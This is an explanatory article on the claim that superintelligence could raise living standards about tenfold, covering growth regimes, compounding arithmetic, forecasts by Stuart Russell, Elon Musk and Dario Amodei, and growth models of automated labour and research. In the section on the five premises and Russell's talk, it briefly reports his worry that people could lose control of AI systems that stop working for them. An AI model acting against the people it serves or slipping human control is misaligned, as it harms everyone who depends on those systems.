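# Superintelligence and a tenfold rise in living standards: what the assumption says and what it depends on

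## Superintelligence, economic growth and living standards: the basic terms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some AI researchers and company leaders expect average living standards to rise about tenfold once such systems are used throughout the economy. This expectation, here called the tenfold claim, combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about economic growth. Its terms come from AI research and economics, and some have more than one current meaning.

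### Superintelligence and its official namesake

AI developers define superintelligence in slightly different ways, but the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A chess program that no person can beat is not superintelligent, because superintelligence implies a broad range of abilities and the program can only play chess.

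Human-level AI, meaning systems that can do most work about as well as people can, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Forecasters also disagree about where that bar lies, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Much of the economic argument needs only this lower bar. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought very fast growth would require AI able to replace human workers in most jobs, including cutting-edge research, starting businesses and running factories. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued much the same in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He thought machines that match people at most important mental tasks would probably be enough. But superintelligence might not meet Davidson's condition, because running a factory takes physical work, and a system could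 outperform every scientist without being able to do that work.

In late 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI is therefore superhuman at some tasks, but not across nearly all cognitive work.

In the United States the word also has a much wider official meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that the old one has in federal law. The term therefore covers any machine-based system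 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, such as a bank's fraud filter. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a legal definition closer to what the name suggests.

Government usage varies. Giella found both terms side by side in State Department and Energy Department material, and Governor Gavin Newsom has told California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses the new term. When its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in November 2026 that SI "could supercharge idea generation", he was talking, as AP explained, about AI in general and not about machines that outperform the best humans. Spelling can help distinguish the two meanings, because the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the US government usually writes it as two.

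### Output, income and productivity

The usual stand-in for living standards is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by population. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) compares countries and centuries in international dollars, a hypothetical currency that buys the same amount in every country and year.

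Average output and average income measure the same quantity because, as Max Roser writes in Our World in Data's *What is economic growth?* (2021), everyone's spending is someone else's income. For a household, a tenfold rise in real income would be equivalent to keeping the same pay while every price fell to a tenth, so that a $30,000 car cost $3,000 and a $1,500 rent fell to $150. GDP per person is an average, so it can rise a great deal while many households gain little.

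It also matters whether a figure refers to total output or to output per person. Total world output equals population times average income, so it can double because the population doubles, with average income unchanged. The tenfold claim is about output per person, while many of the best-known growth figures are about total output.

Economists explain an economy's output by its inputs. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) lists the typical ones as capital (equipment, factories), labour (human workers), human capital (their skills and experience) and the level of technology. Productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of input, most often an hour of work. An economy can grow by using more workers, machines or natural resources, but lasting improvements in living standards come mainly from producing more value with the same or fewer inputs,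 a standard finding of growth research repeated in *AI and the Economy* (2026).

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson estimated that wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and that much of the rest was an indirect return to earlier work, such as that of company founders. He put manufacturing at under 10% of US GDP. An invention that made factories almost free would therefore directly affect a small part of the economy, while one that could replace human work would affect most of it. Growth models that predict large effects from AI rely on this difference.

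### Past growth regimes

A growth regime is a long period in which one mechanism drives output growth at a characteristic rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a sequence of such regimes to estimates of world output over the past two million years. The annual rates below follow from the paper's doubling times.

| Regime | Time for total world output to double | Growth per year |
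|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from about 2 million years ago | 224,000–230,000 years | about 0.0003% |
| Farming, dominant from about 4800 BC | 860–909 years | about 0.08% |
| Industry, dominant from about 1900 | about 15 years | about 4.7% |

Estimates of the industrial economy's doubling time depend on the model. In Hanson's simplest model, a regime with a 15-year doubling time takes over in 1903, after an intermediate regime with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. In the model he prefers, farming and industry reinforce each other, the intermediate regime disappears, and industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy is still moving towards. Growth has not sped up towards that rate since Hanson wrote. In 2021, Davidson put world growth at about 3% a year since 1900, a doubling every 20 to 30 years.

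For most of this history, economic growth came from population growth rather than rising income per person. The early output figures are themselves derived from population estimates, on the assumption that consumption per person stayed roughly constant and near subsistence. The economic historian Angus Maddison, who had somewhat better evidence for later centuries, estimated in *The World Economy* that world population grew fourfold between 1000 and 1820 while average income rose about 50%. Income growth was therefore about 0.05% a year, and at that rate a tenfold rise takes more than 4,000 years.

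Income per person began to grow rapidly only with industrialisation. In the richest countries it has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson saw no sign of acceleration; if anything, recent growth had slowed. Poorer countries can grow faster than this for a time by adopting methods already used in richer ones, which is called catch-up growth.

Researchers disagree about whether history divides into separate growth regimes. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. On that view, growth sped up more or less continuously as a larger economy produced more ideas. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman granted that his curve did not fit the high level of output in 1820 well, and that the accelerations may be best seen as episodes. He also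 thought the data were so bad that advanced statistics might offer little more insight than informal argument. Hanson also acknowledges, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that the evidence on foragers and early farmers is weak. The first two rates in the table are best read as orders of magnitude, but there is no serious dispute that growth was once far slower than it is now.

Hanson also estimated how fast the next regime would be if it resembled the earlier ones, and his preferred model gave a doubling time of about two weeks. The calculation rests on only three past changes in growth rate, including the shift from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of early humans. That makes it very weak evidence for any particular number, though it does count against treating today's growth rate as fixed.

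Explosive growth is much slower than that, though still unprecedented. Davidson defines it as world output growing 30% a year, ten times the recent rate. The world economy would then double every two to three years. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify, and at ten times the speed they would have taken about seven years.

### The arithmetic of a tenfold rise

At a constant growth rate *g*, output after *t* years is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting value. A tenfold rise therefore takes ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

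| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to rise tenfold | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 116 | 1.6 |
| 4% | 18 | 59 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 24 | 11 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 9 | about 700 |

A tenfold rise within 50 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Within 25 years it requires 9.6%, within 15 years 16.6%, and within 10 years about 26%, which is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Without a deadline, a tenfold rise requires no acceleration, since people would be ten times richer in the 2140s at the 2% a year typical of rich countries.

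Population growth makes output per person rise more slowly than total output, but this matters little when output grows very quickly. If population grows 1% a year and total output grows 3%, total output rises tenfold in about 78 years, while output per person takes about 117. If total output grows 30% a year instead, both take about nine years.

### A higher level or a faster rate

New technology can raise the level of output, its growth rate, or both. A rise in the level is a one-time gain, after which output grows at its old pace. A rise in the growth rate compounds for as long as it lasts, so output moves further and further above the path it would otherwise have followed.

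Some estimates of AI's effects concern the level of output, and others concern its growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for world GDP. One starts from a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of AI could leave world GDP 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which works out at 0.68% of additional growth a year. It would take 34 gains of that size, compounded, to make a tenfold rise. In another scenario, growth goes from about 2% a year to 18%, a rate at which output rises tenfold in under 14 years. Warsh's remark about SI, that growth could stay well above its long-run average, was also about the rate.

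Living standards can rise tenfold through slow growth or fast growth, and slow growth has already done it. The average American was 13 times richer in 2022 than in 1860, according to Our World in Data's *Two ways of measuring 160 years of economic growth*, which took growth of only about 1.6% a year. HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* uses Maddison's data to put the world's average income at $1,140 in 1800 and $13,172 in 2008, a more than elevenfold rise at about 1.2% a year. Nine years of growth at 30% would also raise incomes tenfold. If growth then returned to 2%, incomes would rise no faster than they do in rich countries today.

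"Ten times richer than today" and "ten times richer than without AI" are different claims, since some growth would happen without AI. If incomes would have grown 2% a year without it, they would be 1.6 times today's level after 25 years. To be ten times above that, they would have to reach 16 times today's level, which takes growth of 11.8% a year, compared with 9.6% to reach ten times today's level. The best-known version of the tenfold claim, a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about the level of income.

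Doubts about explosive growth do not rule out a tenfold rise in living standards. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), a sceptical reply to Davidson and others, argues that AI will bring a faster but temporary burst of growth, after which the economy will settle at a somewhat higher steady rate than before. The essay describes sustained growth of 30% a year as hard to imagine. But a burst of 10% a year would produce a tenfold rise if it lasted about 24 years.

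## The tenfold claim and the argument for it

The tenfold claim has two versions. In the catch-up version, AI brings the whole world up to a standard of living that well-off people in rich countries already have. In the frontier version, the richest economies also become about ten times richer than they are now. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known calculation for the catch-up version. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recently made a prominent forecast of the frontier version.

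### Russell's calculation

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) estimated the value of general-purpose AI, by which he means systems that can quickly learn to do well at any task that people can do well, alone or in groups. He expected such systems to far exceed people in many areas by the time they matched people in all of them, since computers have much more speed and memory. His general-purpose AI is therefore close to superintelligence, except that it also covers physical work, which robots would do.

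He chose the goal of raising everyone on Earth, sustainably, to a living standard that would seem respectable in a developed country. He took this, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, to mean the 88th percentile in the United States. World GDP would then have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a factor of 9.9. Divided among the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, $750 trillion is about $96,000 each, or $384,000 for a family of four. The $96,000 is more than US GDP per person, which Stanford GSB (2026) put at around $86,000 in January 2026, in newer dollars that buy less.

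Russell also calculated the present value of the extra income, meaning the single sum today that would be worth as much as the whole future stream. He discounted future income at 5% a year, and at that rate $1 a year forever is worth 1 / 0.05 = $20 now. The extra income is 750 − 76 = $674 trillion a year, so its present value is 674 / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, which rounds to his figure of $13.5 quadrillion.

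The arithmetic is right, but it puts the entire increase in the first year. Russell gave lower figures for a slower start, $9.4 quadrillion if the technology phases in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. He did not say how output would rise in the meantime. If it rose by the same percentage each year, it would have to grow 26% a year for ten years or 12% a year for twenty. The present values would then be about $9.5 quadrillion and $7.0 quadrillion, close to his.

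The result also depends on the discount rate, ranging from about $22 quadrillion at 3% to under $7 quadrillion at 10%. The calculation compares the richer world with one that stays at $76 trillion forever, but a world economy growing 3% a year without AI would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years. Counting only the gain from getting there sooner lowers the sum to about $12 quadrillion. These figures all leave out the cost of building the machines.

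Russell's calculation assumes no new inventions. He pointed out that the last tenfold rise in world income, between 1820 and 2010, required factories, railways, electricity, aircraft, computers and many other new technologies. The next, he said, would come from using existing technologies better and on a larger scale. Building a bridge or a factory now takes many kinds of specialists, organised into layers of contractors and subcontractors. General-purpose AI systems would all have the same knowledge and skills and differ only in their bodies: legged robots for construction or surgery, wheeled ones for moving goods, flying ones for inspections. Each person could then have the equivalent of a whole organisation to build things, improve crop yields or teach children to read.

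Russell said this would be possible in principle, "politics and economics aside", and then listed some of the difficulties that phrase leaves out. Companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology and its benefits, and economic incentives might slow its spread. Land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. So the $750 trillion is an estimate of what the technology could make possible, and he attached no date or probability to it. In 2022 he thought general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

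He used the number mainly to explain why so much money was going into AI. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) put the minimum cash value of artificial general intelligence at around $15 quadrillion and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer. Both the essay and the talk were mainly about the danger that people would lose control of such systems, in which case the $15 quadrillion would be of little use to them.

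### The multiple with current figures

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world GDP at just over $128 trillion for 2026, well above Russell's $76 trillion. The newer figure is in 2026 dollars and Russell's are in older ones, so dividing his $750 trillion by $128 trillion, which gives 5.9, is not a valid comparison.

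His $76 trillion looks like a figure for about 2016. The IMF (2025) put world output at market exchange rates at $82.0 trillion in 2017 and an average of $71.4 trillion over the ten years before. Growth rates from the same source and from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) imply that real world output at market rates will have grown about 31% between 2016 and 2026. That raises $76 trillion to about $99 trillion in the same prices and lowers the multiple from 9.9 to 7.6. The population has also grown, and World Report Now's *GDP, current US$* puts it at 8.2 billion. Providing each person with $96,000 would take about $790 trillion, eight times current output.

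Market exchange rates also make poor countries look poorer than they are, because rents, haircuts and most other services cost less there than in the United States. Purchasing power parity (PPP), the basis of international dollars, corrects for this. The correction raises world GDP considerably, to $124.7 trillion in 2017 by the IMF's figure. It doesn't change Russell's target, which is a US living standard at US prices.

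| World GDP used | Amount | Multiple needed to reach $750 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's figure (market rates, about 2016) | $76 trillion | 9.9 |
| 2026, market rates, no correction for inflation | $128 trillion | 5.9 |
| 2026, market rates, 2016 prices | $99 trillion | 7.6 |
| 2026, PPP, 2017 prices | $163 trillion | 4.6 |

PPP is the better basis for a claim about living standards, and at PPP Russell's goal now requires a little less than a fivefold rise. The target could reasonably be raised, though, because the US economy grew about 24% between 2017 and 2026, almost as fast as the world economy, so today's 88th percentile is higher than the one he used. If the goal were pegged to current US living standards, the multiple would stay near ten at market rates and near six at PPP.

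### Musk's forecast

In March 2026, Musk predicted on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis (*Elon Musk*, 2026) that the economy would be at least ten times its current size in ten years. He called this a "fairly comfortable prediction" as long as current trends continue and there is no third world war.

Musk did not say which economy he meant. But world output could not rise tenfold just from poorer countries catching up with the United States. If all 8.2 billion people reached the US average of $86,000, world GDP would be about $705 trillion, six times its 2025 level at market rates. To reach tenfold, rich countries would have to grow as well. Musk does expect the United States to grow much faster. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'*, reported him saying that only AI and robots could solve the country's national debt.

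According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), the IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, with the United States at 2.3% in both years. If the IMF is right, growth would have to average about 32% a year over the following eight years to meet Musk's forecast. That rate is above the threshold for explosive growth.

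Musk's reasoning depends on robots as well as AI software. At Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said that output in an economy with many humanoid robots is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots, and predicted that robots would outnumber people. World GDP in 2025 was about $14,400 per person, according to *$150 Trillion Global Economy (2030)* (2026). As a rough estimate, if each robot produced that much, adding nine times current output would take nine robots per person, or 74 billion. If each produced as much as the average American, it would take about 12 billion. AI software that does office work would reduce the number of robots needed. Tesla's robot, Optimus 3, was due to start production in summer 2026, very slowly at first, and Musk expected high volumes around summer 2027.

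He was just as confident about research, saying in the March interview that each new AI model was already built largely by the one before it. He said the process could run without people by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. He also described AI progress as a series of S-curves, in which each breakthrough looks unstoppable until its returns diminish and another one is needed. That pattern is a reason to distrust any ten-year forecast that extends a current trend, including his.

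Musk also expects prices to fall, because output would grow faster than the money supply, and expects governments to hand out enough money for a "universal high income". He thinks machines would eventually run out of things to do for people, and guessed that this might happen when the economy is around a thousand times its present size. A tenfold rise is well short of that, so his forecast does not depend on people having unlimited wants.

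In January, according to Akram's (2026) summary for the World Economic Forum, he had argued that AI, robotics and solar power could bring unprecedented abundance if they could be deployed more broadly. By July he was predicting an "age of amazing abundance" in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), where he also said that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.

### A poor country and a rich one

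The two versions ask for quite different things, as two countries can illustrate. The first is a poor country that reaches today's US level. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses this case in some detail. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives GDP per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Closing that gap takes a rise of more than 37-fold, so a tenfold rise would still leave the region at about a quarter of the US level. At 3% growth per person, closing it would take about 123 years, and at 10% it would take 38. (The gap is smaller at PPP.)

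Several East Asian economies sustained growth of 10% a year in the last decades of the 20th century. Amodei credits human planners who used a few key policies, such as promoting exports, and suggests that AI advisers might do as well or better. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of technologies AI has helped develop. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in five to ten years, and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level.

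The claim about Africa roughly holds at the slow end of the range. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by 6.2, which takes $2,000 to about $12,400, or less per person if the population grows. The claim about the rest of the developing world is harder to accept. To pass $75,000 at that rate in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000 per person, and many developing countries are far below that.

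Amodei calls the scenario a goal that will not happen by default. He is less confident that AI can fix economies than that it can invent technologies, because economies involve many human constraints, including corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse the technology. He also notes that automation may make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. But this case requires no new discovery. The poor country would need power stations, roads, hospitals and factories of kinds that already exist elsewhere, and people or machines able to build and run them.

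If the United States became ten times richer, GDP per person would rise from $86,000 to $860,000. No large country has come near that level, so there would be no richer country to copy. The last tenfold rise in American incomes took well over a century and a long series of inventions. If AI could do all existing work but invented nothing, Americans could still become richer by having many more machine workers. But they would mostly get more of the goods and services they already have, and at some point extra cars and restaurant meals would add little. Growing tenfold at a reasonable speed therefore probably requires inventing new products and methods much faster than people do now.

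A tenfold rise in one rich country would also raise the world average by much less than tenfold. If US output rose tenfold from its 2026 level of $32.6 trillion and every other economy stayed the same, world GDP would go from about $128 trillion to $422 trillion, a factor of 3.3. Average world income would more than triple, even though no one outside the United States had gained anything.

### The five premises

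The argument for the tenfold claim has five premises:

1. AI can do nearly all work, including research.
2. Firms, governments and households embed it widely, so that it does much of their regular work and has authority to act.
3. Compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI), energy and machines can grow enough to supply all this work.
4. No weak link (a task that is still needed and still slow) or scarce good holds total output back.
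5. The extra output reaches most people as better lives.

If the first three premises are true, the world would have a very large supply of capable, cheap labour. Under the fourth, that labour would produce output, and under the fifth, the output would raise living standards. Someone can accept the first three and still reject the tenfold claim, for example because they expect permits, scarce land or distrust of machines to slow everything else.

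| Premise | Catch-up version | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do nearly all work | Ordinary work, including physical work. Research helps but is not essential | Ordinary work and, very probably, research |
| 2. Wide embedding | Everywhere, including countries with weak institutions | In the rich countries |
| 3. Growth of inputs | Energy and machines for 8 billion people at a rich-country standard | Several times what rich countries use now, unless new methods use much less |
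| 4. No weak link or scarce good | A mild form, since rich countries already live this well with many slow tasks. World supplies of land and materials could still run short | The full form |
| 5. Better lives for most people | Part of the goal, so it cannot fail without the claim failing | A separate question, since an average can rise while most people gain little |

Russell's calculation mainly concerns the first premise. He sets aside politics and economics, which leaves out most of the second and fifth, and his remark about land, attention and raw materials raises a doubt about the fourth. He says the result should be sustainable, which is a condition on the third, but he does not estimate how much energy or material it would take. In the Moonshots with Peter Diamandis interview, Musk covers more of the argument by discussing robot production, energy and payments to households, but he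 gives no calculation that connects them to the figure of ten.

Russell's main worry concerns the fifth premise. Extra output improves people's lives only if the machines keep working for people, and he doubted that current ways of building AI would guarantee this. He also imagined a gentler failure, in which people leave machines to run civilisation and gradually lose the ability to run it themselves. Measured GDP could be very high in either case.

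If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. But the premises are connected. AI that can do research might also design cheaper power plants and better robots, which would make the third premise more likely, and it might find ways around some slow tasks. The premises can also be partly true. If AI could do three-quarters of all work, or if only some countries embedded it, living standards might still rise two- or threefold.

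The argument needs stronger premises if the goal has a deadline. Russell set none, so his goal would still be reachable if hospitals took decades to adopt the technology and countries took decades to build the power plants. Musk's forecast allows ten years for all of it, including building the factories that would make the robots.

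## How replacing human labour could speed up growth

Income per person in the richest countries has grown about 2% a year for more than a century, and economists designed their standard growth models to explain this steady growth. The same models predict much faster growth if machines can replace human workers. A shortage of labour normally holds growth back, because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers.

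### Why more machines are not enough

A simple version of the standard model has three inputs, which are capital *K*, labour *L* and the level of technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

*Y* is output, and the exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour today, about a third and two-thirds. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The extra machines add less than the first ones did because the same number of people have to run them all.

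Machines also wear out. Each year people save a share *s* of output and spend it on new machines, while a share *d* of the existing ones wears out, which economists call depreciation. Capital therefore grows at a yearly rate of

*s* × *Y*/*K* − *d*

Suppose people save 25% of output, output starts at a third of the value of the capital stock, and depreciation is 5% a year. Capital initially grows 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05 = 3.3% a year. But once the capital stock has doubled, output per unit of capital has fallen from 0.33 to 0.21, and capital grows only about 0.25% a year. Growth stops when the capital stock is 2.15 times its original size and output is 29% higher, because all savings then go to replacing worn-out machines.

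Rich countries have avoided this fate because technology has made each worker about 2% more productive each year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the main growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain why inventors have focused on such technology. Capital grows with output but labour does not, so labour is the scarcer input, and the most profitable inventions are usually those that get more out of it.

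### When machines do the labour

If machines can do everything workers do, then doubling the number of machines doubles every input, and output doubles too. Output is then simply proportional to capital, *Y* = *aK*, where *a* is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe *a* as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. The growth rate is

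*s* × *a* − *d*

With the same numbers as before, growth is again 3.3% a year, but it never slows down, because output per unit of capital no longer falls. With a constant population, people would be ten times richer after about 70 years, even without new inventions. If instead people save 40% of output, a year's output equals the capital stock, and depreciation is 10%, then growth is 0.40 × 1 − 0.10 = 30% a year, and a tenfold rise takes nine years.

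Both economies are fully automated, but the first grows about as fast as the world economy does now. The main difference is that a machine takes three years to produce output equal to its price in the first economy and one year in the second.

A rough calculation for the United States shows what this means for the price of a machine. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million. US output was about $29 trillion in 2024. If one machine can do all the work of one person, and ordinary equipment and labour keep their present weights in production, machines alone could sustain the following growth rates.

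| Price of a machine that replaces one worker | Yearly output per $1 of capital | Growth, saving 25%, depreciation 5% | Growth, saving 40%, depreciation 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | $0.14 | −1.6% | −4.5% |
| $226,000 | $0.33 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100,000 | $0.57 | 9.4% | 13.0% |
| $43,500 | $1.00 | 20.0% | 30.0% |

The first row is roughly the price at which replacing a worker becomes profitable. No one yet sells a machine that can do everything a worker can. But Trammell and Korinek argue that if such machines are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if they never get cheaper. At $850,000, though, the machines would wear out faster than savings could replace them, so growth would still depend on new technology.

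Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, calculated how cheap machine workers would have to be for explosive growth. In their model, which ignores depreciation, the world economy grows more than 30% a year if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. They estimated the cost at $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a guess that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. At that price a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is normal for Western countries and low for East Asian ones.

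However, the $15,000 seems to be the cost of one year's work, and the model should use the cost of adding a worker to the stock. On the paper's own assumptions about chips, the hardware for one worker would cost about $19,000, or $37,000 with three years of electricity. The saving rate would then have to be between 23% and 38%. The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters even more, because if the true figure is 10^16 calculations a second, explosive growth is out of reach at 2023 prices. Chip prices for a given performance were halving every 2.5 years, so it would take about eight years to make up that factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

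Machines also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays lower growth only slightly in their model, but the effect is larger in the 30% case above. If new machines start work one year after people pay for them, growth falls from 30% to about 22%. With a two-year delay, growth falls to about 18%, and a tenfold rise would take 13 or 14 years instead of nine.

Whether people would save 40% of output is uncertain. Automation would shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income, and this would tend to raise saving. But if retired people held most of the capital, they might spend it instead. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to cancel the effect of steadily improving machines.

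Growth is much faster if machines keep improving, because *a* then rises. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add technological progress at a rate *g* to the fully automated economy, which makes the growth rate *g* + *sa* − *d*. If technology improves 2% a year in the slow economy with a saving rate of 25%, growth starts at 5.3%, reaches about 14% after 35 years and passes 30% after 70. The tenfold rise takes a little under 30 years.

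Land and other natural resources would slow this down, because nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5%. If the share stayed at 5%, growth would eventually level off at 1/0.05 = 20 times the rate of technological progress. The multiple is 1.5 today, when capital receives a third of income, so progress that now supports growth of 2% a year would support about 27%. The result depends on resources remaining a small part of total costs as output multiplies.

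More machine workers also might not make each person much richer, because without new inventions the machines would mostly supply more of what people already have. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this makes explosive growth harder if AI doesn't also speed up research. They argue, however, that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would require an enormous increase in output but no new technology.

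### The research feedback loop

Research is also work, so AI that replaces workers could replace researchers. Davidson argues that a feedback loop drove growth for most of history. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richest countries, because people there began to have fewer children as they got richer. Davidson proposes that AI could restore it, with extra output paying for more AI systems instead of more people.

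The standard equation for research is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

*R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The ratio of the two exponents, *r* = λ/β, matters most. If *r* is a third, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

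Human researchers can't multiply like that for long, so growth eventually slows to a rate that population growth can support. If machines do the research, the economy can buy more of it as output rises. Suppose technology doubles. Output doubles as a direct result, and it goes on rising as people save part of the extra income and buy more machines. In total it doubles 1/(1 − α) times, where α is the exponent on capital, a third in the model above. The research budget grows by the same amount, and it buys *r* times as many doublings of technology. One trip round the loop therefore turns one doubling of technology into

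*r* / (1 − α)

doublings. If this number is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, each round is smaller and the effect fades. The condition for acceleration can also be written as *r* + α > 1, which is the form that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

| Exponent on capital (α) | Doublings of output per doubling of technology | Doublings of technology after one round, if *r* = 0.32 |
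|---|---|---|
| 1/3, as today | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.68 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.95, machines do all work and natural resources earn 5% | 20 | 6.4 |

The first row describes an economy in which AI does all the research and people still do most other work. Growth would speed up for a while as spending on automated research rose, but it wouldn't keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run rate of technological progress would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, a small gain. They add that the temporary burst might still matter a lot, because automated researchers could invent the machines that automate everything else during that time.

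In some models α is the share of tasks that machines can do, and the loop would take off once that share reached about two-thirds. Aghion and colleagues prove a similar result for partial automation, and Trammell found and corrected an error in their published proof. These results hold only if cheap, plentiful tasks can substitute reasonably well for scarce ones. If they can't, the scarce tasks hold back growth, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes only when machines can do every task.

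### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while income per person in the richest countries has kept growing at the same rate. The most likely explanation is that each further advance takes more work than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* for the US economy as a whole at 0.32, the figure in the table. Some of the apparent decline in research productivity may be due to a fall in researchers' average talent, which probably happened as research took a larger share of the workforce. Another team that allowed for this put *r* at about 0.6. AI would avoid this fall in talent, since a company could run many copies of its best model.

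Estimates of *r* vary widely between industries. Computer chips doubled in efficiency about every 18 months while the number of people working on them grew only a fifth as fast, which implies an *r* of about 5. That estimate may be too high if the chip industry benefited from discoveries made elsewhere.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software efficiency has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. That would put *r* above 1, high enough for software research to accelerate without more or better chips. But counting only researchers leaves out other inputs, especially computing power for experiments, so the true value of *r* could be lower.

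Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people must learn more and more to reach the frontier of a subject. AI might avoid this problem because it can absorb far more existing knowledge. The other is that the easiest discoveries come first. They compare this to fishing in a pond, where better anglers don't increase the number of fish.

The historical record is also consistent with extra researchers adding almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. The estimate of 0.32 is a ratio, so it would be the same if λ and β were both close to zero, and growth would then have a ceiling that no amount of AI labour could raise much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this objection to the usual method, which infers the strength of the loop from past growth rates. Trammell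 and Korinek think AI might be less limited in this way than people are, because AI systems can get larger as well as more numerous, and their parts can exchange information far faster than human colleagues can.

Commercial incentives could also limit research. A company recovers the cost of an invention while its product is the best available, so it might never do so if better products appeared every week. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, AI speeds up one stage of research but growth falls, because the stage done by humans is no longer profitable. Both this objection and the ceiling on research apply mainly to the research loop. If technology improves at a constant rate and machines do the rest of the work, growth still accelerates, as in the example where it passes 30% after 70 years.

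### Several loops at once

AI could speed up its own progress by writing better AI software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that software improvements alone would be enough to sustain acceleration, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the most likely to sustain acceleration, but it also needs the most construction. These figures are the authors' judgements about progress in AI, which may not raise the output of the whole economy by as much.

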